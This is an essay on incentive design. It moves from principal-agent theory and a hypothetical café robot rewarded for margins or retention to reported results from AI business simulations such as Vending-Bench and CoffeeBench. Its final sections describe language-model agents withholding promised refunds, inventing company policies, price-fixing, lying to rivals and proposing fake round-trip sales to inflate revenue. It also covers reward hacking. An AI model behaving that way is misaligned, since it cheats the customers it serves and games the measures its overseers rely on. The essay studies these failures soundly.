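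Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled the idea mathematically. In their model, a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as a worker, who divides effort among several tasks. The principal can measure some of the results, perhaps imperfectly, and pay for those. Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers based on pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover.

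What happens depends on how the tasks interact. Tasks are substitutes if more effort on one makes further effort on the other more costly to the worker, and complements if it makes the other easier. Suppose the employer can measure only task 1. For a worker who does not mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best rate of pay comes down to

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

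Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. $C_{12}$ is how quickly the cost of further effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of further effort on task 2 rises with effort on task 2 itself. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 1 and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.6, the employer should pay only 0.4 for each unit of effort on task 1. If the tasks are complements and the ratio is −0.6, she should pay 1.6, because encouraging task 1 also encourages task 2.

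Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus for the part of a job that can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her without these. Any bonus for punctuality would lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time, so a fixed wage is best even if he does not mind risk. The proof relies on two assumptions about people: the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and up to that amount he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the owner's wishes.

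Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to sales staff. They suggest that salespeople also build goodwill, meaning customer satisfaction and loyalty, which they assume the firm cannot measure. Their model therefore favours lower commissions for employed salespeople than for independent ones. They found a similar pattern in fast food. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no incentive pay. An employed manager does not own the restaurant's future value, so a strong reward for this month's sales would draw her attention away from it. The pattern fits the theory, though other explanations could fit it too.

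In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) argue against Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can then be sensible. A café owner who pays a bonus for speed and hopes for courtesy may know her staff well enough to expect both. Kerr would call her "a fortunate bystander", since her reward does nothing to produce the courtesy, which on either view depends on motives her staff already had.

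### How far is a robot like a worker?

*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in the same principal-agent framework as Holmstrom and Milgrom's. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) makes the comparison in detail. Employers leave gaps in contracts because they cannot foresee everything, each further clause takes effort to write, and courts cannot verify some things. Designers leave gaps in reward functions for much the same reasons. In one case the paper cites, a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair, and the mechanics mislead customers about what needs repairing. Honest diagnoses are harder to count than completed repairs, just as the café's honest advice is harder to count than extra pastries.

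The comparison between workers and robots is weaker on where the conflict comes from. A worker has her own goals before she takes the job, and her employer has to compete with them. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note, a robot starts with no such goals because its designers supply them. A conflict arises only if the designers give it a reward that differs from what people want. The robot also doesn't get tired or bored. It still has to divide its time between speed and care, but it doesn't need a bonus to work harder.

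For this reason, the advice to use weak incentives does not carry over directly. If the café's software multiplied every margin by one tenth, the robot's best policy would stay the same, because the smaller rewards would rank all policies in the same order. A fixed wage corresponds to a constant reward, which gives every policy the same score, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, such a reward is unhackable but trivial.

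Weakening the money reward can change the robot's behaviour only if something else also influences that behaviour, such as a second reward or a penalty for moving too far from a policy that was courteous to begin with. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, for example, suggest that a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than its designers could provide, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving can have its full effect.

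Workers also rely on law and social norms to fill gaps in their contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a well-known example in which a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward does not account for vases. A person hired to carry the boxes would walk around it. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed, and that any court or colleague would read her contract as including a duty not to break things. A barista on commission similarly knows that she should not sell a third espresso to someone who is shaking, even if her contract does not say so. A robot that learns only from profit margins cannot draw on such norms unless its designers give it a way to.

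Many AI systems fall somewhere between these two cases, because they have absorbed some human aims from earlier training. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to them. They use a number λ for how far the evaluation drives an agent's behaviour, as opposed to aims that it has already absorbed. For every quality $i$ of the work, people give it a true weight $w_i$, and the evaluation gives a weight $r_i$ to each quality it covers. The agent acts as if the weights were

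$$\tilde{w}_i = \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i$$

for qualities that the evaluation covers and $(1-\lambda)w_i$ for those it misses. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into the missed qualities than would be best for people, and typically puts in less.

In the café, suppose speed and care each have a true weight of 1, and the evaluation covers only speed, also with a weight of 1. The robot then maximises $\sqrt{s} + (1-\lambda)\sqrt{c}$. When λ is 0.5, the robot gives care half its proper weight and chooses eight units of speed and two of care. Customers get a value of 4.24, less than the 4.38 they had with the baristas. If λ is below about 0.35, they are better off than before. A robot that learned from speed alone has a λ of 1 and chooses ten units of speed and no care. Partly learning the true goals may therefore reduce the harm to customers without preventing it.

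Wang and Huang present reward hacking as inevitable under any finite evaluation, a stronger claim than their model alone can support. Agents may not divide their effort as neatly as the model assumes. Effort on a quality the evaluation measures can also improve one it misses, which Wang and Huang accept would reduce the distortion. They propose experiments that vary the evaluation and the number of tools an agent has as future work.

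In this argument, the number of tools matters because tools interact. Five tools form ten pairs that might go wrong together, and twenty form 190. If a fixed share of those pairs matters, and spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the evaluation covers a shrinking share of what could go wrong. A café robot that gains access to loyalty accounts, refunds and prices on top of its menu would be a small example.

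Wang and Huang identify one advantage that designers have over employers. An employer cannot directly observe how a worker weighs courtesy against her bonus, but a designer can examine a reward function before anyone uses it and calculate which qualities it will favour or neglect. However, the calculation starts from a list of qualities that people value, so it cannot reveal one that nobody thought to list.

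## Would rewarding long-run profit or retention be enough?

Rewarding long-run profit might spare designers from having to list everything customers value. Suppose the café's owner rewards the robot for each customer's lifetime value instead of the margin on a single visit. A customer who dislikes lukewarm coffee, a confusing menu or the robot's tone of voice can stop coming. The lost margin then lowers the robot's reward for whatever drove her away, even if nobody thought to specify it. The owner doesn't have to run surveys or decide how many cents a friendly greeting is worth, and she wants the long-run profit anyway. If satisfied customers come back and dissatisfied ones don't, a reward for lifetime value already accounts for satisfaction. On this view, the original financial reward failed only because it left out profit from future visits.

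No robot can wait years for its reward, so software would have to estimate the part that comes later. In the café, a returning customer is worth 40 if the robot attends to her from then on. Attending to her today scores 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40, and pressing her scores 6 + 0.7 × 40 = 34. The robot picks the higher score at each visit, and it learns within seconds of an order what it would otherwise have learned slowly from next month's sales.

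The estimate of long-run profit is only as accurate as the return rates behind it, which a model would have to learn from data such as loyalty-card records. Since the customers who most dislike being pressed to buy leave first, these records could make pressing customers look safer than it is.

### How closely do satisfaction and profit go together?

*Customer Satisfaction, Market Share, and Profitability* (Anderson et al., 1994) compared a satisfaction index for Swedish firms with accounting measures such as return on investment. The findings support a link from quality to satisfaction and from satisfaction to profitability. *Customer satisfaction, loyalty behaviors, and firm financial performance* (Mittal, Han and colleagues, 2023) later pooled 535 correlations from 245 articles. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no such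 link.

| Compared with satisfaction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Word of mouth | 0.68 |
| Retention, as customers' stated intentions | 0.65 |
| Retention, as actual behaviour | 0.21 |
| Spending | 0.28 |
| Return on assets | 0.22 |
| Sales | 0.15 |
| Profit | 0.10 |
| Market share | 0.05 (statistically indistinguishable from 0) |

Satisfaction is much more closely related to whether customers say they will come back (0.65) than to whether they do (0.21), and this gap matters most for the café. It probably arises partly because studies often measure satisfaction and intentions in the same questionnaire. The robot experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Chan also measured intentions, so they may overstate how strongly treatment affects real return visits.

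A correlation of 0.21 is still strong enough for the argument to hold. If the café robot attended to a random half of its customers and pressed the rest, the correlation between satisfaction and returning next week would be 0.25. With the same figures, attending earns twice as much from each customer as pressing does, because a modest difference at each visit adds up over many visits.

The link to profit is much weaker. A correlation of 0.10 means that satisfaction accounts for about 1% of the variation in profit between firms. Mittal and colleagues say their results for profit and sales are similar to those in *Customer satisfaction and firm performance* (Otto, Szymanski and Varadarajan, 2020), which analysed 251 correlations from 96 studies. They suggest that the firm-level correlations are smaller because profit is further removed from the customer's experience. Rents, wages and competitors'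 prices also affect profit.

Anderson et al. also give a reason why gaining market share might lower customer satisfaction, along with preliminary evidence. A firm could therefore grow while its average customer becomes less satisfied.

These correlations come from businesses that people ran in ordinary ways, as do the café's old sales records, so they don't show what would happen if a firm deliberately gave up some customer satisfaction for money. The pooled evidence supports using lifetime value as a reward in a typical market, but it doesn't guarantee that this would work for a robot that searches for exceptions.

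### Google's experiments with fewer advertisements

Google faced a choice much like the café's when deciding how many advertisements to show with its search results. An extra advertisement brings in money today but may also lead people to ignore advertisements. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured the second effect.

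An ordinary A/B test shows one version of a page to some users and another version to the rest, often for only a few days. Running the test for longer does not isolate what users have learned, because the immediate effect of the change is much larger and varies with the seasons and other updates. The team therefore added a second stage. For about three months, one group of browsers got the changed advertisements and another got the usual ones. In the second stage, both groups got the same advertisements, so any remaining difference in how often users clicked had to come from what they had seen before.

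But this method gave no result until the treatment had ended. To follow the change as it happened, the team ran a parallel experiment that showed the changed advertisements to a new random set of browsers each day, drawn from a large pool that otherwise saw the usual version. On any given day, the long-exposed group and the new group saw the same advertisements, so the difference in their behavior showed how far users' habits had shifted.

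Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the shift to the quality of the advertisements users had previously viewed or clicked, including the pages they led to. The team built a model that predicts the long-term effect from quality measures available early, and used it to set the objective for later experiments. In 2011 Google changed its advertising auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

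This is good evidence that measuring results over a longer period can reverse a commercial decision, in the direction users would probably want. But the account is the company's own, and the summary gives no figure for the money gained. The experiments also measured clicks, so they detected users' annoyance only when it made them click less.

A café with loyalty cards could copy the design. For three months, the robot would pressure one random group of regulars and attend to another. It would then attend to both. If the first group still came less often than the second, or had stopped listening to suggestions, the owner would know that the pressure had caused it. The test would mean treating some customers badly, which is a reason to keep that group small.

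Google's users could also protect themselves easily, since ignoring an advertisement takes almost no effort. The effect on revenue was strong because so many people could do this.

### Customers who never return, and customers who always do

The same robot, with the same margins of 4 and 6, could work at an airport kiosk or in a hospital canteen. Customers at the kiosk are about to board a plane and never return. Hospital staff have half an hour for lunch and nowhere else to go, so 95% of them return to the canteen the following week whatever the robot does.

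| | Chance of returning: attend | Chance of returning: press | Lifetime value: attend | Lifetime value: press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café | 0.9 | 0.7 | **40** | 20 |
| Airport kiosk | 0 | 0 | 4 | **6** |
| Hospital canteen | 0.95 | 0.95 | 80 | **120** |

Pressing earns more at both the kiosk and the canteen, whatever the discount factor γ. The kiosk has no later visits to discount. In the canteen, pressing the nurses is worth 6/(1−0.95γ) and the other policy is worth 4/(1−0.95γ), so pressing earns one and a half times as much for every γ.

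The three results follow from one rule. Without discounting, attending earns more only if pressing raises the rate at which customers leave by a larger factor than it raises the margin. Rewarding long-run profit therefore protects customers to the extent that they can and do leave. Here pressing multiplies the margin by 1.5. In the café it triples the weekly leaving rate, from 10% to 30%, so pressing earns less. In the canteen the rate stays at 5%, so pressing earns more. Even if pressing drove a few nurses to bring their own lunch and raised the rate to 7%, the factor would be only 1.4, and pressing would still earn about 86, compared with 80 for attending.

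Lifetime value could also include the new customers whom the kiosk's customers bring in by talking to other people. Word of mouth has the highest correlation with satisfaction in the table from Mittal and colleagues. Suppose each traveller whom the robot attends to brings in 0.4 new customers on average, through reviews and recommendations, and each one it presses brings in 0.1. Counting the customers whom those customers bring in, and so on, attending is worth 4/(1−0.4) and pressing 6/(1−0.1). Both come to about 6.67. Recommendations could therefore replace return visits, but four newcomers for every ten travellers is a high rate for an airport kiosk. The till also cannot connect a newcomer with the person who recommended the place.

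In the canteen, regulars might learn to refuse the pastry without listening, just as Google's users learned to skip advertisements. The extra margin from pressing customers to buy it would then shrink, but as long as any remained, pressing would still earn more, and the nurses would have to sit through the offer every day.

Google's search engine is a real case similar to the canteen. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Google's share of general search queries was 89.2%, and 94.9% on mobile devices. In 2020 the company tested the effect of making its search results worse for about three months. It lowered their quality by one point on an internal scale, about twice the drop that removing all of Wikipedia would cause. Global search revenue fell by only 0.66%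 to 0.99%.

The judge treated the result as direct evidence of monopoly power, because a firm with strong rivals could not lower its quality so far without worrying about losing customers. A Google witness warned that a much larger drop in quality might cost the company far more traffic. Three months may also be too short for people to change a habit. On the $146 billion of advertising revenue that the opinion gives for 2021, a loss of about 1% would come to between $1 billion and $1.4 billion a year. A reward for long-run profit would still have discouraged the drop in quality if it saved less than that, but because of the lost revenue rather than because users were getting worse answers.

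In one set of Google's experiments, users could easily skip a poor advertisement, and the company cut its advertising. In the other, a large drop in search quality barely affected revenue, and users had few familiar alternatives to the search engine. A designer who wants to know whether lifetime value will protect customers should therefore ask what they can do when they are unhappy and how easily they can do it.

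### Making it hard to leave

Customers influence the reward through their ability to leave, so a robot can also raise the reward by making it harder to leave. Suppose the café sells a coffee pass that renews weekly until the customer cancels, and the robot handles cancellations. It can cancel a pass when she asks, or it can offer a discount, ask for her reasons and send her to a website. If the second approach raises the chance that she is still paying next week from 0.9 to 0.97, her lifetime value at a weekly margin of 4 rises from 40 to 4/0.03, or about 133. The owner would record higher retention and long-run profit, but the customer would be less satisfied.

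Retention on its own is an even worse reward, because it ignores the profit margin. A robot that gave drinks away at a loss of 1 each might bring 95% of customers back every week, and each customer would cost the café 20 in the long run.

Mittal and colleagues define retention as a customer's choice to continue the relationship, but a subscription database records only whether payments continue. When leaving is easy, continued payments reflect that choice, so they look like a good measure of loyalty. Optimising for them can make them a worse measure, because one way to keep customers paying is to make it harder to leave.

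The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law, accused Amazon of exploiting this difference with Prime, its paid membership for fast delivery and video. According to Quartz's summary of the FTC's account, a customer could join in one or two clicks, but from 2016 to April 2023 cancelling took four pages, six clicks and a choice among fifteen options. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war, and designed it mainly to stop people from cancelling. The complaint alleges that managers slowed or rejected simpler versions because they would hurt Amazon's finances. The FTC also cites a draft internal memo which warned that a clearer enrolment process would cause a "shock" to business performance.

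The case went to a jury trial in September 2025 but settled on the second day, so the jury never decided whether the allegations were true. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and up to $1.5 billion to customers (Alston & Bird, 2025), but admitted no liability (LaPresse, 2025). The settlement requires a cancellation process that "must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time consuming", as quoted in FOX 13 News' *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges*.

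People, not a learning algorithm, designed these cancellation pages. But firms routinely test versions of a page against each other, and an algorithm that chose the version by how many members stayed would pick the most obstructive one, even if nobody intended to trap members.

Long-run profit includes the $2.5 billion settlement, but rewarding it might still not deter a robot, because the settlement came about nine years after the alleged practice began. With a weekly discount factor of 0.99, a cost nine years away is weighted at less than 1% of its full value. A robot that learns from experience also can't learn from a fine until somebody imposes one. If the designers want the robot to take the law into account, they have to put the law into the reward or restrict what the robot may do.

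The American bank Wells Fargo had similar trouble with a different measure. Its managers used the number of accounts and other products per household as a proxy for the depth of a customer relationship, and they pushed branch staff towards a target of eight. The measure had a sensible basis, because spending rises with satisfaction and Mittal and colleagues count the number of services a customer buys as a measure of spending. One of the studies they draw on used that measure in retail banking.

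Under pressure to meet their targets, Wells Fargo branch staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. By the bank's analysis, staff opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. Only about 85,000 of those deposit accounts incurred fees, which totalled about $2 million. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined the bank $100 million in September 2016, and in 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations into the practice. The extra accounts were bad for customers and nearly worthless to the bank, so a bank that maximised long-run profit would have had no reason to want them.

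### When a means becomes the end

A bank values a second account for what the customer may later do with it, and a café values a continuing membership for the same reason. Rewarding a robot for the account or membership itself treats a means as an end, and Marklund and colleagues show that even a small degree of this error can lead to very bad outcomes.

In their three-state example, where the goal is worth 20 and the agent leaves the ordinary state one time in a hundred, the best policy averages about 0.186 per period. A state's value includes its reward and the rewards that the best policy can expect from there on. The step has a reward of −1, but its value is high because an agent that has reached it is past a wait that averages a hundred periods. At 0.186 per period, avoiding that wait is worth 18.6.

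Marklund and colleagues describe a faulty reward as a mixture of the two, up to a change of scale or starting point:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how much the designer has confused the two. The table shows value relative to the ordinary state.

| | Ordinary state | Step before the goal | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
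| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Faulty reward, β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.96 | 19.98 |

The agent stays on the step forever, even though the faulty reward looks almost right, with the goal still worth about twenty times as much as the step. Staying earns the agent 0.96 in every period, while going on to the goal earns an average of only 0.21. In this example, any β above about 0.06 is enough to make the agent stay, and 0.006 is enough if the goal is worth 200 and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is one in a thousand. The theorem shows that, in the three-state example, any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, makes staying on the step the best policy under the faulty reward if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

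Designers can introduce the confusion by hand. Because subscribers tend to be profitable, for instance, they might add a bonus for each customer who stays subscribed. The confusion can also come from human feedback. Suppose a manager compares pairs of short recordings from the counter and prefers the clip in which a customer signs up for the coffee pass, because she expects good things to follow. A common learning method treats her choice as a judgment of only what happened during the clip, so it learns that signing up is good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of single steps, this method learns the value and not the reward, which is the case of β = 1. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

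Marklund and colleagues point to a real agent with this fault. Researchers trained it in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, using a reward learned from people. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder and fetch a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there because it already received reward for getting close.

A setting is vulnerable when the agent can rarely reach the truly rewarding states and can easily keep returning to states that are promising but unrewarding in themselves. An ordinary café fits this description poorly, because the robot can serve a good coffee at every visit. A dating service or a recruitment agency fits better, because success is rare and ends the subscription, while another month of searching is easy to sell. If such a firm rewarded a robot for retention, the robot would have a reason to keep customers hopeful but unmatched.

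The example also assumes that the agent can stay on the step indefinitely, but customers can leave. Suppose that in each period on the step, the agent has some chance of returning to the ordinary state, as a firm does when a subscriber gives up and it has to find a new one. With β = 0.1, staying is then better than going on to the goal only if that chance is below about 4%. The agent would go on to the goal at the café's ordinary leaving rate of 10%, but would hold the customer on the step at the 3% rate achieved by the obstructive cancellation process. Easy cancellation can therefore remove the incentive to keep customers waiting.

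The example also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for the faulty reward and that nobody corrects the reward when the agent gets stuck. Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will not be an exact mixture of reward and value.

A designer can still reward progress towards retention and avoid this trap by using a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999, which Marklund and colleagues cite. The robot gets a bonus when a customer's expected value rises and loses the same amount when it falls. It is therefore rewarded once for signing someone up and not again for keeping her as a customer, and the bonuses cancel out over time. The robot learns faster but ranks its policies as it would have without the bonuses, so if the underlying reward is long-run profit, it still pressures the nurses in the hospital canteen.

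## What have AI systems done when money was their only goal?

Language models have run simulated shops where, as in the hospital canteen, customers seem to keep buying however badly the shop treats them. The models got their money goal from a prompt, not from a reward in training. They had to deal with complaints, prices and competitors for a simulated year, and their written reasoning often shows why they treated a customer as they did.

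### A simulated vending machine

Most of this evidence comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. *Vending-Bench*, by its founders Backlund and Petersson (2025), describes a test in which a language model operates one vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks for wholesalers with a search engine, orders stock by email, sets prices and has the machine refilled. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates how much customers buy each day. The run ends if the business can't pay its fee for ten days in a row.

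The first models were erratic. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, while a person who played once for five hours finished with $844. But in its worst run, Claude decided to close the business, and when the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

The second version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who write in to ask for refunds on faulty items. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so a refund lowers it and customer satisfaction doesn't directly raise it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports each model's score as an average over five runs. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, usually four models run machines at the same location, sell to the same customers and can email each other.

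Models have become much better at making money in this test. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports an average balance of $8,018 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with a previous record of $5,478. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182 by July 2026.

### What happened to the refunds

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to study 20 models in this simulation, some alone and some in competition. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, the researchers asked the models to maximise profit for a year, without telling them to cut corners or forbidding it. Some models refused refunds by calling a defect normal variation between products. Others cited company policies that did not exist.

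The models also had to pay for the text they produced while reasoning, so thinking about a complaint cost money. In their logs, the models go from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without review. Suppose a refund costs $2.50 and considering a request costs 5 cents. A model that grants half the requests spends an average of $1.30 on each. A model that considers every request and refuses it spends 5 cents on each, which it could save by ignoring them. The café robot's margin creates the same incentive if the cost of serving a customer includes the time spent listening to her.

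These findings come from *Robber Bots* (2026), a working paper that Soltes and Jung wrote with Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) note that *Robber Bots* gives examples of misconduct but does not measure how common each kind was. The study is therefore good evidence that models behave this way under a profit goal, but not of how often they do.

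Andon Labs compared individual models and found that they handled refunds very differently. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 promised one customer a refund and then withheld it because "every dollar matters". In a year-end note, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among the things that had gone well, according to Claude World. Its successor, Opus 4.7, received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also received hundreds and paid them all.

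TechFeed reports that Opus 5 left complaints that called for a refund unanswered. It did not repeat the false promises, so customers weren't told to expect a refund, but they still didn't get one.

### Refusing was not needed to win

When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 competed in the Arena, GPT-5.5 made more money, even though it refunded every customer. A competition in July 2026 had a similar result. GPT-5.6 Sol, which reportedly paid refunds, finished with about $7,400. TechFeed reported that Opus 5 finished with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

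Among models running alone, the pattern is less reassuring. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 each had the highest average balance of the models tested up to that point, and all three withheld refunds. (TechRepublic describes Opus 5's record as coming from the competitive version, but TechFeed gives it as the average for solo runs, which fits better with the $7,000 it made against rivals.)

However, withheld refunds probably explain little of these balances. The goods are snacks and drinks that sell for two or three dollars. If a model received 200 valid requests in a year, refunding them all at $2.50 each would cost $500, less than 5% of Opus 5's balance. Supplier prices affect the balance far more. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 bargained suppliers down to about half the price that the next model, Opus 4.8, accepted.

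Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 but earned much less. Andon Labs found no deception by it, though it still took part in price-fixing. Its losses came from ordinary business mistakes rather than from honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also left its machine mostly empty and kept its cola price well above its rivals' even after sales had stopped.

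A broader comparison by Li and colleagues also found no sign that success depended on misconduct. They ranked twelve models by the profit each made when running alone, then compared that ranking with how often each lied, manipulated, threatened or colluded in emails to its competitors. The correlation was −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With only twelve models, though, the study could have missed a moderate link.

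Refusing refunds could still have been profitable. If a refusal saved $2.50 and had no other consequence, GPT-5.5 would have ended with a balance $2.50 higher. A learning algorithm trained on the balance for long enough would tend to learn to refuse refunds, but GPT-5.5 was not learning from the balance, and it paid them.

### Customers with no memory

Whether a refusal has other consequences depends on how the simulation calculates sales. In Backlund and Petersson's first version, a language model supplies a reference price, a normal level of daily sales, and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price, for each product. The simulation adjusts normal sales for the gap between the actual price and the reference price. With an elasticity of −1.5, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by roughly 15%. The simulation then adjusts for the day of the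 week, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer, adds random noise, and caps sales at the machine's stock.

This calculation does not depend on how the business has treated anyone, so the simulated public buys as much the day after a hundred unpaid refunds as after a hundred paid ones. Backlund and Petersson don't comment on this, and their paper describes a version without refund requests, so Andon Labs may have changed the formula since. If it has not, the environment itself leaves out retention. Every customer then keeps buying regardless of treatment, like a nurse in the canteen, and refusing refunds earns more over any period.

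Because the agent never loses business by treating customers badly, the refusals can't show whether it would treat them better if it did. The models may not have known this, however. If a model thought customers might stop coming, it had a commercial reason to pay at least some refunds, so a model that paid none either gave that risk little weight or guessed correctly that the simulation did not include it.

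The newer *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) does include a form of customer loyalty. Six AI agents run the farms, roasting companies and shops of a small coffee trade for 90 simulated days. Customers who find a shop sold out buy from its competitor, while a shop that keeps a product in stock gradually gains regulars. This rewards reliability, but the test still doesn't penalize shops for lying to customers or ignoring their complaints. In the main experiments, the model being tested ran a roasting company, which sells to shops and never deals with coffee drinkers.

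### Price-fixing and false claims

Customers can also lose money without complaining if shops agree to charge them more. In one of the runs that Soltes and Jung studied, three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one agent found another selling below the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war".

GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a similar agreement in July 2026. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol suggested that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, so although it paid refunds, it was evidently not honest in other respects. Customers in the Arena almost always pick the cheapest option, so Sol could take most of the trade from anyone who kept the agreement by charging one cent less.

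Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. It once abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi's competitors undercut its prices. Opus 5 also set up a wholesale business without being asked, and offered other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Li and colleagues measured how often competing AI agents made false claims, manipulated, threatened or proposed collusion in their emails to each other. They used a language model to classify 2,583 emails from 20 competitive runs of an earlier set of 13 models, then checked factual claims against the simulation's records. They labelled 12.6% of the emails misaligned, meaning that the email did at least one of these things, and every run contained at least one such email. When they repeated the whole procedure with classifiers from two other companies,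 the rates were 11.5% and 10.4%.

About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, and about 21% concerned collusion on prices or markets, so collusion appeared in roughly one in forty of all the emails. The emails went to competitors, so the false claims deceived other businesses, and only the collusion would have affected what customers paid. The study gives no comparable rate for messages to customers.

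Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email when their stock was low (the odds were 1.58 times as high) and when the recipient had recently sent them one (1.65 times). Falling revenue had no detectable effect, though Li and colleagues could test this on only 196 emails. They warn that these associations don't establish what caused the misconduct.

### Was it deliberate?

Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the misconduct "was not an accident", and that the agents chose to refuse refunds and fix prices to increase profit. The agents' written reasoning supports this in some cases. Claude Fable 5, for example, described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model justified its misconduct this way more than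 any other model the company had tested.

Li and colleagues' results are more mixed. Of 218 misaligned emails with reasoning available, only 33 had reasoning that explicitly confirmed the intent, and most of those concerned collusion. The 218 emails included 131 false claims, and the main classifier confirmed intent in none of them. Many false claims were about payments, such as an agent telling a competitor it had sent money when it had not. The agents could have checked all of these payment claims in their bank records, and in 73% of cases they had looked at those records within the previous simulated day.

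Bad record-keeping could therefore explain many of the false claims. But the researchers saw only summaries of the models' reasoning, which may have left out some evidence of intent. They also found 69 emails that looked acceptable even though the reasoning showed the agent was knowingly misrepresenting something. The price-fixing seems to have been mostly deliberate, but it is unclear whether the false claims were.

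Whether a model intends harm matters less to the customer than it would in court, because a model that never reads her complaint, since reading costs money, can harm her without intending to.

### The end of the year

An agent scored only until a fixed date has the same incentive as the café robot in the last two weeks of its rental contract. Fable 5 reportedly skipped a refund because the run was about to end.

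Li and colleagues found that the odds that an email to a competitor was misaligned fell by about 10% for every 30 simulated days, which over a year would leave them at roughly a quarter of their starting level. They had expected misconduct to increase towards the end of the year, as it should have if this incentive had dominated. They suggest that agents may test their competitors early on and then settle into a routine. The worst-behaved businesses may also have gone bankrupt first, but that can't be the whole explanation because the decline also appeared within individual agents. Refunds might follow a different pattern, but the result suggests that prompted models don't simply work backwards from the final day the way the café robot's calculation does.

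### What a different target did

Sugiura and colleagues changed the target as well as the setting. In their main experiment, each agent had to maximise its net income. Two recent models did best, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ($15,925 on average over three runs) and GPT-6 Astra ($14,369). In a second experiment, the researchers gave the two competing roasting companies a revenue target.

Under this target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two companies sell goods back and forth at inflated prices. Each sale would count as revenue for one of them, although neither would gain anything. Sonnet 5.5, the top earner in the main experiment, refused every such proposal, but other models often accepted. GPT-5.5, the top earner in the Arena, had also refused to cheat.

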